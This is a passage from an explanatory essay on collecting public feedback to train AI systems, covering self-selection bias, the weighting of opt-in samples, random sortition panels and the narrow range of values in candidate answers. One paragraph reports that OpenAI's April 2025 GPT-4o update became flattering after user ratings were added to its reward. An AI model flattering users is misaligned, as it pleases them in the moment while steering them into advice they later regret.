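OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of power users contributed a significant part of the dataset. They warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests. Many other people seem to have preferred asking questions to judging answers. Writing an opening prompt was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which prompts to continue, and 78% of the conversations in the full dataset are single prompts still waiting in that lottery.

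The website encouraged heavy use by giving volunteers points for each task, levels to reach, and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. This is a cheap way to get more work from unpaid people, but it presumably appeals most to those who like leaderboards, and people with little free time are unlikely to appear on them.

A reply also earned more points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and it could lose points if they agreed in voting it down. Volunteers both wrote and ranked the candidate answers, so a contributor who wanted to climb the leaderboard had a reason to write what the regulars already liked. An unusual view could then be missing from the rankings because nobody had written an answer expressing it.

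The project's instructions further narrowed the range of values in the feedback, much as InstructGPT's instructions to its labelers did. They asked contributors to follow the project's guidelines when ranking replies, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and set aside their personal beliefs.

About 62% of respondents said they found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and more than 95% said they were glad to have contributed. These figures warrant the same caution as the demographic ones, because people who found the work dull had probably left before the questionnaire went out.

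### People with a stake in the result

Open participation also lets in people who care more about the outcome than about the answers they are judging. Developers watch Chatbot Arena's ranking closely, so an employee or fan of one company may want to vote for its model whatever it writes. Others may want to spoil the data. The site makes this harder by hiding the models' names until after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues also tested a way to find suspicious voters. Their method compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags the person if the differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

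They tested the method on 25 accounts that had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary accounts. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 accounts, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 bad accounts. People who typed sensible prompts but voted strategically might be even harder to identify, since nobody could label them by hand for such a test.

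A more basic difficulty is that the method detects unusual votes, which sincere people can also cast. Someone who consistently prefers short, blunt answers that most voters dislike may have a voting record much like a manipulator's. A filter strict enough to keep out organised voters therefore also removes some of the variety that the open invitation was supposed to bring.

OpenAssistant left more of this to people. Its moderators decided whose messages to check using a "Trollboard", which ranked users by their negative labels, reports and down-votes. An automated toxicity detector rated the messages they deleted as more toxic on average than the ones they kept, so the moderators were probably removing much of what they should have. Most deleted messages still scored low for toxicity. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that factual errors or poor grammar could explain many of those deletions.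 Some messages were removed only because they replied to a deleted one.

### Paying people to take part

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by paying people. Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, lets researchers set quotas for groups that would otherwise be scarce. PRISM, a preference dataset, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries who were recruited this way. Payment also gives people with little interest in AI a reason to finish the task.

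But quotas can only draw on people who have signed up. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, recruited 331 German citizens through Prolific. To stop any one group from dominating, the study divided recruitment into six combinations of education and sex. Even so, only 37% of the participants were women. The study set no targets for age or politics. The participants' median age was 30, in a country where the median is in the mid-forties, and they averaged 3.8 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

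Other Prolific samples look much better on standard measures such as age and sex. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 51% of the 960 participants were women and 37% were 55 or older. Yet 93% used generative AI, and 29% had a background in technology. The high rate of AI use could come from the panel, the topic or the recruitment method. A reward model trained on feedback from such a group would have very little data from people who avoid chatbots, even though the group's age and sex figures would look fine.

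Pay also affects who takes part. In *Who is the public?*, an essay on an August 2026 workshop at Berkeley about public feedback, Dai (2026) notes that a typical academic study promises up to $10 an hour. This is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but can be significant money elsewhere. The workshop's participants were unsure how this pay affects who takes part. It presumably puts off people who can earn more in the same hour, though some may answer surveys for fun or to fill spare time.

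### Feedback buttons

Pressing a thumbs-up button takes less effort than joining a project, and in principle the button can collect feedback from all of a product's users. ChatGPT's users are much more varied than any group of volunteers described above. But OpenAI's figures on language and gender cover ChatGPT users in general, and those who press the button may be a very different group.

Users give feedback only if they notice the feedback button, understand its purpose and think pressing it is worth the effort. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) describes a study by academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay that found common problems at each of these steps. Feedback tools were hard to find, their wording was unclear, and their designers had paid little attention to how users would benefit. The researchers think well-designed feedback could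 be a representative way to monitor AI systems, and they tested a prototype intended to be quicker and more pleasant to use. Better design would at least avoid losing feedback from people who just couldn't find the button.

Most users will still leave no feedback most of the time. Even for Chatbot Arena, a site built to collect votes, Arena, the company that now runs it, reports more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations. This is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some of the site's features don't involve voting.

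It would be a mistake to count the silent users as dissatisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study feedback that people leave without meaning to rate anything, such as copying an answer. They write the relationship as

observed feedback = satisfaction × action

where each term is 1 or 0. The product is 1 only if the user liked the answer and also did something about it. A user who was happy but simply closed the window produces a 0, and so does a user who hated the answer. The same ambiguity affects a thumbs-up button. A thumbs-down button helps with the users who press it, but tells developers nothing about those who press neither.

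Some kinds of answer also attract more feedback than others, regardless of quality. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people often copy factual answers into a document but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. If 70% of users are satisfied with a factual answer and 20% of those copy it, 14% of all users copy it. If 80% are satisfied with a casual conversation and 2% of those copy it, 1.6% of all users copy it. A reward model that treated copying as approval would rate the factual answer almost nine times as highly, although fewer people were satisfied with it.

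Wang and colleagues address this by training two estimators together, one for how likely users are to be satisfied with an answer and one for how likely they are to act. An answer that few people copy is then penalized only slightly if people seldom copy answers of that type. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet, because a copying rate of 14% could come from 70% satisfaction and 20% action or the reverse. Their experiments used existing datasets with known ratings and simulated which users would act, so they can't show how well the method handles the habits of real users.

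The correction also doesn't account for differences between users. Both estimators use only the prompt and the answer, so they can adjust for people seldom copying conversational answers, but not for some people seldom clicking on anything. If teenagers press the heart button freely and their grandparents never do, the estimates of satisfaction will mostly reflect teenagers.

Meta had feedback from both users and trained annotators when it developed its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, the last eight released to the public. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down, a "love" emoji and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. The main reward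 came instead from trained annotators who compared answers. The team used only two of the user signals, continued conversation and thumbs up, and only to select examples for further training.

Meta's users still influenced the model through their conversations. The team sampled these to keep a spread of languages, regions and purposes, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then judged many of the answers, often by how engaging they were. Most of the judgements therefore came from a much narrower group than the very broad one that supplied the prompts. This seems to have served Meta's aim of making characters more engaging, since seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long tests. It isn't evidence about values, because it was neither the annotators' nor the users' role to say what values the characters should have.

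The flattery problem in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports Meta's caution, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People rate an answer right after reading it, when flattery is still pleasant and they haven't yet seen the results of bad advice. Someone who followed the advice and regretted it a week later would have to return to the old conversation to change their rating, and hardly anyone will do that.

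### Three different publics

Dai distinguishes between users, people recruited for studies or polls, and anyone who wants to make a report. Calling them all "the public" hides differences in how they came to give feedback.

Feedback from users is valuable because it comes from real situations, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product. Dai has studied posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and thinks they gave a fair picture of ChatGPT's users and their concerns at the time, but calls those users "a very particular choice" of public. The choice of public can reverse the result. Emma Pierson, a speaker at the workshop, showed polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

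Researchers can include non-users in a study and ask everyone the same questions, but the setting is less realistic. A person paid $10 an hour to compare two answers about a divorce may choose differently from someone who is getting divorced.

People who report on their own initiative choose what to report as well as whether to report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such reports from the public and combining them to evaluate AI systems already in use. Self-selection is much less of a drawback for this purpose. Drug regulators accept reports of side effects from anyone because they need to hear from patients who had bad reactions. But 50 reports don't show what share of patients had the reaction, so regulators need other studies to find out.

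OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena opened websites and took feedback from whoever chose to contribute, much as a voluntary reporting scheme does. Fitting a single reward model to these contributors' choices treats them like answers to a representative poll, even though the percentage preferring each response depends on who heard about the project and had time to take part.

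## How far can self-selection skew the result, and can weighting repair it?

Self-selection skews a result when people's opinions are related to whether they take part. If most volunteers are young men, the percentage who prefer answer A will still be right as long as young men prefer it exactly as often as everyone else does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how large an error a relationship between participation and opinion causes.

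### An exact formula for the error

In a hypothetical town of ten people, five prefer answer A. Four people take part in a poll, and three of them prefer A. The poll result is 75% but the true share is 50%, so the error is 25 points.

We can give each person two numbers. The first is 1 if they took part and 0 if they didn't. The second is 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. Three people have a 1 for both, so the product of the two numbers averages 0.3 across the town. If taking part had nothing to do with opinion, that average would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The difference, 0.1, is called the covariance. Dividing it by 0.4, the share of the town that took part, gives the error of 0.25.

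Meng's identity is the same calculation with the covariance split into its parts. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities times the standard deviation of each. If a share f of the population takes part, the standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). So

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between taking part and preferring A, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of opinion in the population. For the town, this comes to 0.41 × 1.22 × 0.5 = 0.25.

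The formula is only algebra, so it holds regardless of why people joined, but it assumes that the recorded choices are their real preferences.

Random sampling works because it makes ρ extremely small. In a random draw from N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or about 0.00003 for a billion people. When people decide for themselves whether to join, ρ can be much larger.

### A million votes worth forty

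Suppose one million of a chatbot's one billion users give feedback, so that f is 0.001 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.6. If the correlation is 0.005 and the spread of opinion is 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points.

If 46% of all users prefer answer A to answer B, about 54% of the feedback will be for A. The reward model's score for A minus its score for B should be ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16, but it comes out at +0.16. The last stage of training then pushes the chatbot towards A, even though most users prefer B.

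A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals 0.079 when m is about 40. The million votes therefore carry about as much information on this question as 40 random ones. Anyone who treated the votes as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points, but the actual error is about 80 times as large. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of larger datasets to make people more confident in a wrong answer.

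The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's estimate for the 2016 US presidential election. He found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large online survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. His rough guess was that all the polls late in the campaign together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their answers were about as informative as those of 400 randomly chosen voters.

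Nobody knows the right value for preference data, and nobody can work it out from the feedback, which includes only people who took part. In the chatbot example, a value as small as 0.005 means that 117 of every 100,000 people who prefer A give feedback, compared with 85 of every 100,000 who prefer B, so people who prefer A are about 37% more likely to take part. Open projects can easily produce a skew like that. In OpenAssistant's survey of its volunteers, men outnumbered everyone else about eight to one. If 56% of men and 36% of everyone else prefer A, then 54% of a crowd with that mix will prefer A, compared with 46% of a population that is half men.

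If ρ stayed at 0.005 as the pool grew, about 59 million contributors would reduce the error to 1 point. But there is no reason to expect ρ to stay constant. If people who prefer A remain 37% more likely to join, 54% of a pool of ten million will still prefer A, and ρ will have risen to about 0.016.

An error of 8 points changes which answer scores higher only when opinion is nearly even. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, roughly what we would expect if a typical pair of answers split people 84 to 16. For such a pair, a skewed crowd will usually prefer the same answer as the whole population and get only the size of the gap wrong. Close splits are more likely on contested questions, where values matter most.

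None of this justifies going back to 40 contractors, who are not a random sample of users and may well be more skewed than the crowd.

### The vaccine surveys

Testing the formula requires knowing the true answer to a survey question, which is rarely possible for opinions but is possible for vaccination. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

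| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Error in May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post from an address list | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate, with margins of error that included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey collected over 4.5 million responses between January and May, but a week of its data in April estimated the national rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have.

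Weighting explains some of the difference. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education or race, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. But the Household Pulse adjusted for both and was still off by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues also took one wave of Axios–Ipsos answers from March and weighted them only by age and gender, as crudely as the Facebook survey. Their estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook's at the time. Most of the gap therefore came from differences in who answered.

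Surveys in other countries also had large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 responses at a time, was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys missed the official rate by more than chance could explain. The median error was 9.8 points.

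In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected to an early version of the American analysis. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect sudden local changes, which a constant bias doesn't hide. Data that could be worth only ten answers for estimating the vaccination rate was also much more useful for ranking the states. They found that matching the survey's ranking would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

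This seems right, and it applies to chatbots. If thumbs-down ratings double overnight, a developer can learn a lot from the change, even if the people who press the button are unusual. Training a reward model is harder because the sign of the gap between two answers' scores depends on whether more or less than half of the population prefers one to the other. That requires estimating levels rather than changes, which the Facebook survey did very badly.

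Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that applying the formula to a survey's total error can't separate self-selection from wrong answers. In one of their examples, only vaccinated people respond and half of them misread the question. The survey's estimate of 50% happens to be correct, so the formula gives a defect of zero. Some of Facebook's 17 points may have come from people who didn't like to admit being unvaccinated. Preference data has the same problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so unreliable answers may matter as much as missing people.

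### Weighting the people who came

Survey researchers have a standard remedy called post-stratification. They sort people into groups, such as age bands, and give each person the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Here is an invented pool of 1,000 contributors who are much younger than the population:

| Age | Share of population | Share of contributors | Weight | Prefer answer A |
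| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 60% |
| 30 to 54 | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 45% |
| 55 and over | 30% | 5% | 6 | 30% |

Weighting lowers the share of contributors who prefer A from about 55% to 45%, which matches the population and gives the score gap the correct sign. To use the weights in a reward model, the developer multiplies the loss for each choice by the weight of the person who made it.

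Weighting makes the estimate less stable. It gives fifty older people 30% of the influence, so a few unusual ones among them can move the result. The weighted estimate is about as stable as one from 390 people with equal weights.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) rounds the weights to whole numbers and copies the labels of under-represented people that many times. The test used models that detect offensive language and hate speech. These are not reward models, but they also learn from people's disputed judgements.

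The team started with 3,000 tweets and 12 real judgements of each. They simulated a population with equal numbers of lenient and sensitive people. Lenient people were less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and sensitive people were more likely to, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced training set had six simulated labels of each type per tweet. One skewed set had six lenient labels and three sensitive ones per tweet, and another had nine and three. For PAIR, the team took the six-and-three set and duplicated every sensitive label.

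They trained a small language model on each set and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of real annotators who found each tweet offensive. Models trained on the skewed sets made worse predictions, and the error grew the more the two types of people differed. The PAIR model did about as well as the one trained on balanced data. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, PAIR brought no clear improvement across the whole test set, though it seemed to help on tweets on which annotators disagreed.

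The skew hardly affected the F1 score, a common measure of whether yes-or-no verdicts are correct. If 70% of people find a tweet offensive and a model predicts 58%, its verdict is still right. Developers often test reward models similarly, by counting how often the model picks the answer people preferred. That test could miss a good deal of sampling bias, because a model can score the preferred answer higher and still get the size of the gap between the two scores wrong.

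Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR had favourable conditions. There were only two types of people, the team knew each person's type, and type alone explained the differences in opinion. So the experiment confirms that weighting works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show how often they hold for real contributors.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested weighting on feedback from real people in the PRISM dataset. To make a chatbot reflect the values of US adults, they matched contributors to that population on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. They trained one model on unweighted feedback from all 1,394 contributors, another on the same feedback with weights, and a third on feedback from a panel of 145 people chosen to meet quotas. The training method learns directly from people's choices,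 without a separate reward model. An AI judge ranked the models' answers against 75 principles based on the proposals and votes of about 1,000 Americans.

The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, barely better than chance. The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8%, with only a tenth of the data. The panel's make-up is probably not the main cause. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighting matches, on average, what training on many such panels would do, so if make-up were the main cause, the weighted model should have done about as well. They drew a single panel for the main experiment, so luck may have played a part. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States.

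### Where weighting fails

Weighting treats the contributors in each group as typical of that group. Suppose 10% of Brazilian women in their thirties are AI enthusiasts. Among the enthusiasts 70% prefer answer A, and among the rest 40% do, so the true figure for the group is 43%. But enthusiasts are keener to join and make up half of the group's contributors, so 55% of contributors prefer A. Whatever weight a developer gives these women, the group will still count as 55% in favour of A. If the same thing happens in every group, the weighted pool will match the census on age, sex and country but still show a majority for A, when most people prefer the other answer.

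The Pew Research Center measured how much of this hidden difference remains in practice. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) compared more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online panels against 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. Without weights, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. The best of many weighting methods removed about 30% of that error, leaving about 6 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 made almost no difference.

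The choice of characteristics to weight on mattered much more than the statistical method. Sophisticated techniques never reduced the error by more than 0.3 points beyond the simplest one, but adding political characteristics such as party and ideology to the usual demographics reduced it by 1.4. On questions about political engagement, demographic weights removed only 2.9 points of the 22.3-point raw error, while adding the political characteristics cut it to 10.6. Adding them could also change which side was ahead. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law, was 51% with demographic weights and 46% when political characteristics were added.

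A developer would need to know which characteristics play that role for chatbot answers. Enthusiasm for AI and patience with long text are obvious candidates. But official statistics don't record how many people are impatient with long text, so the developer has no population share to put in the formula. Many sources of feedback don't even record age or sex, so their feedback can't be weighted at all.

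Weighting cannot represent a group that is missing from the data. OpenAssistant's data, for example, had no messages in Hindi to weight. A developer can merge the missing group with a similar one, but that means guessing that the two agree. Weighting works little better when a group is nearly missing. If a group is 5% of the population but supplies only two of 10,000 contributors, each of them gets a weight of 250, and their views represent the whole group.

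Large weights also give contributors a reason to lie about who they are. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a sample of the public to discuss policy, have faced this problem when choosing members from volunteers. One common selection method, Leximin, tries to raise the chances of whoever is least likely to be picked. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that volunteers who guess which characteristics are scarce can claim to have them and raise their own chance of selection to as much as 100%. Similarly, an online contributor who wants more influence over a chatbot could claim to belong to an underrepresented group, such as 80-year-olds, and few websites would check.

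### Inviting people at random

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to ask. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests borrowing the methods of citizens' assemblies. Organisers invite a large random sample of the public, then draw the final panel at random from those who accept, usually with quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that because so many people decline, it is unrealistic to assume, as theorists often do, that members are drawn directly from the population.

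When invited people refuse to take part, the sample becomes self-selected again. *Barriers to vaccine acceptance in the adult population of mainland Finland, 2021* reports that 20.6% of 10,105 invited people answered its survey, and that the young, the less educated and people outside the cities were under-represented. Even people who have already joined a survey panel mostly don't reply. For *The Relationship between US Adults’ Misconceptions about COVID-19 Vaccines and Vaccination Preferences*, an American panel invited 4,526 members, and 22.7% completed the survey.

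If people who prefer answer A are 37% more likely to accept an invitation, the result will be as wrong as with volunteers. Random invitation helps because it removes some of the earlier steps where people drop out. In the previous section's example, a 1.5-fold advantage at each of four steps made group A 84% of the pool. If an invitation reaches everyone and includes a tablet for those who need one, only joining and staying can skew the pool, and group A's share falls to 69%.

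Both of the big vaccine surveys invited people at random, but neither could reach everyone. Facebook could invite only its own users, and Reinhart and Tibshirani put the typical response rate for surveys on the platform at about 2%. The Census Bureau could reach only households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos instead recruited its panel from postal addresses and gave internet access to members who had none. One wave included only 21 of these people, but leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

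Another advantage of random invitation is that organisers know how many people they asked. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) combined data from a real panel with a public survey to estimate how likely each volunteer had been to accept. Their selection method then favours volunteers who were unlikely to accept, so that everyone in the population has a nearly equal chance of representation. Like all weighting, it can account only for characteristics that someone recorded. The organisers of an open website can't easily make even this estimate, because they don't know who saw the invitation and ignored it.

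The main drawback is cost. At a 20% response rate, recruiting a panel of 1,000 takes 5,000 invitations, plus reminders, payment and perhaps some tablets. Panel members also can't each judge every prompt. InstructGPT's preference data covered about 33,000 prompts, and asking 1,000 people about each would take 33 million judgements.

A developer could use the panel for contested questions and volunteers for the rest. Where both have answered, Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. If a million volunteers provide as much information as 40 random people, and a good random panel has 1,000, the volunteers should get about 4% of the weight. They would still be useful for the thousands of prompts the panel never sees, at least where the majority is large enough that an 8-point error wouldn't reverse it.

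## Can people express values that the candidate answers do not contain?

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply says that healing takes time, and another suggests talking to friends. A contributor who thinks the reply should draw on the person's faith can only pick the secular reply they dislike less, and their choice will look the same as one made by someone with no interest in religion.

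The example is adapted from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a study done mostly at Meta. They compare the problem to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

A simplified reward model shows what goes wrong in training. Say it scores answers by adding up two features:

r = w₁ × warmth + w₂ × religious content

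Training uses only the difference between two scores, so when neither answer has any religious content, the second term drops out and no choice between them can change w₂. If 600 of 1,000 people pick the warmer reply, the data are the same whether ten of them or 500 would have preferred a prayer. Real reward models don't have a separate weight for religion. They would still give a religious reply some score, but that score would be a guess based on the base model and on people's choices about other things. Recruiting more religious contributors wouldn't fix this if the answers they compare still had no religious content.

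### What 15,000 people chose

To find out how often candidate answers leave values out, Zhang and colleagues classified values along two dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which place more emphasis on reason and acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

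The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents these as the two major dimensions on which the world's cultures differ. Zhang and colleagues treat them only as a minimum test, since preference data that can't capture such broad differences will probably miss finer ones too.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and each participant saw 20 of them in a local language.

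Every prompt came with four short answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama also drafted the other three, with instructions to reflect different perspectives on one value dimension. The researchers selected these three by hand, choosing one from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest dealt with gender roles or individualism.

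Each person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, with a secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

The countries hardly differed, which is surprising because the two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. But that survey covers topics like God, abortion and national pride, not everyday requests like writing a wedding toast. For everyday prompts, a project may gain more from recruiting a wide mix of people within each country than from adding countries.

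Many participants also preferred Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if all four answers had been equally popular. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices from their main analysis because the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. The exclusion is reasonable, but it also removes the cases where people preferred what the model writes without special instructions. Including them shifts scores towards self-expression, though many people still lean towards survival values and opinion on tradition stays evenly balanced.

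### What 21 models offered

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o labeled which side of the balanced answer each new answer fell on. Its labels matched the researchers' 80–84% of the time for tradition and 88–91% for survival.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of human preference scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

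We can't conclude from the 41% alone that people hold stable, differing values. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were equally common. Without the default choices, about three choices per dimension remain. If everyone had picked at random among the other three answers, 63% of people would score at least 0.5 on any one dimension, and 40% would do so on both. Random clicking would therefore produce almost the same figure if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint.

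The evidence about the models is firmer. Developers usually collect candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. A setting called temperature adds randomness to its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

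Drawing more answers is an expensive solution. If each answer has a chance p of being traditional, a set of n independent answers includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a set of four answers includes a traditional one 15% of the time, p is about 4%. Raising that 15% to 60% would take about 23 answers, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer. Few contributors would read 23 answers carefully.

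The values in the models' answers vary somewhat with language. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values. A small Llama model, asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi. A multilingual project may therefore get more varied answers as well as more varied contributors.

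Collecting answers from several models may add little variety, because different models often write much the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 100 open-ended prompts using a measure of textual similarity on which identical texts score 1. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

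*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that such figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. But the paper also found plenty of repetition. When 15 newer models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The rest contained many rarer ideas, which suggests that the models can produce alternatives but seldom do so by default.

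Training on human preferences may contribute to the sameness of candidate answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers that a base model is already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data doesn't remove this effect, because a reward model that learns the preference perfectly will still push a chatbot towards conventional answers. That chatbot may then supply the candidate answers for the next round of feedback.

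### Asking for all four answers at once

Zhang and colleagues address this by giving one model the user's prompt and asking it to generate four responses "that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each. The model writes the answers one after another in a single text, so each new answer builds on the text of the earlier ones and can take a different position. Software then splits the text at the markers, and contributors see four separate answers as usual.

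They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In ordinary sampling, the model generates each answer separately and tends to return to the same kind of answer. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's ordinary answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task, while another said that life isn't only about productivity.

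The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values didn't fall. These gains are large for one extra sentence of instructions, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

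Other work suggests that the gain isn't unique to this study. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that asking for several answers in one pass produced more variety than sampling them separately, at comparable quality. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a likely reason: models trained to follow instructions can describe a range of opinions that they fail to reproduce when they answer one call at a time.

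Some instructions to be original work less well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several, including telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. The texts became less alike, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A developer who checks candidate answers only for varied wording could easily miss how few distinct ideas they contain.

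### What models learned from the answers

More varied answers are useful only if a model can learn more from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, whose contributors often talked about values. They prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that the same Llama model wrote together as a group.

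An AI judge stood in for the contributors. In one run it always preferred the most traditional answer, in another the most secular-rational, and so on for each of the four values. The team then trained two Llama models, of different sizes, in four ways:

- Prompt steering puts ten preferred answers into the prompt as examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
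- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the judge supplied the reward.

Finally, the same judge compared the trained models with the originals. A model that has learned nothing should win about 50% of the time. These are the results for the larger model after DPO:

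| Value the judge preferred | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models | One model, answers written together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

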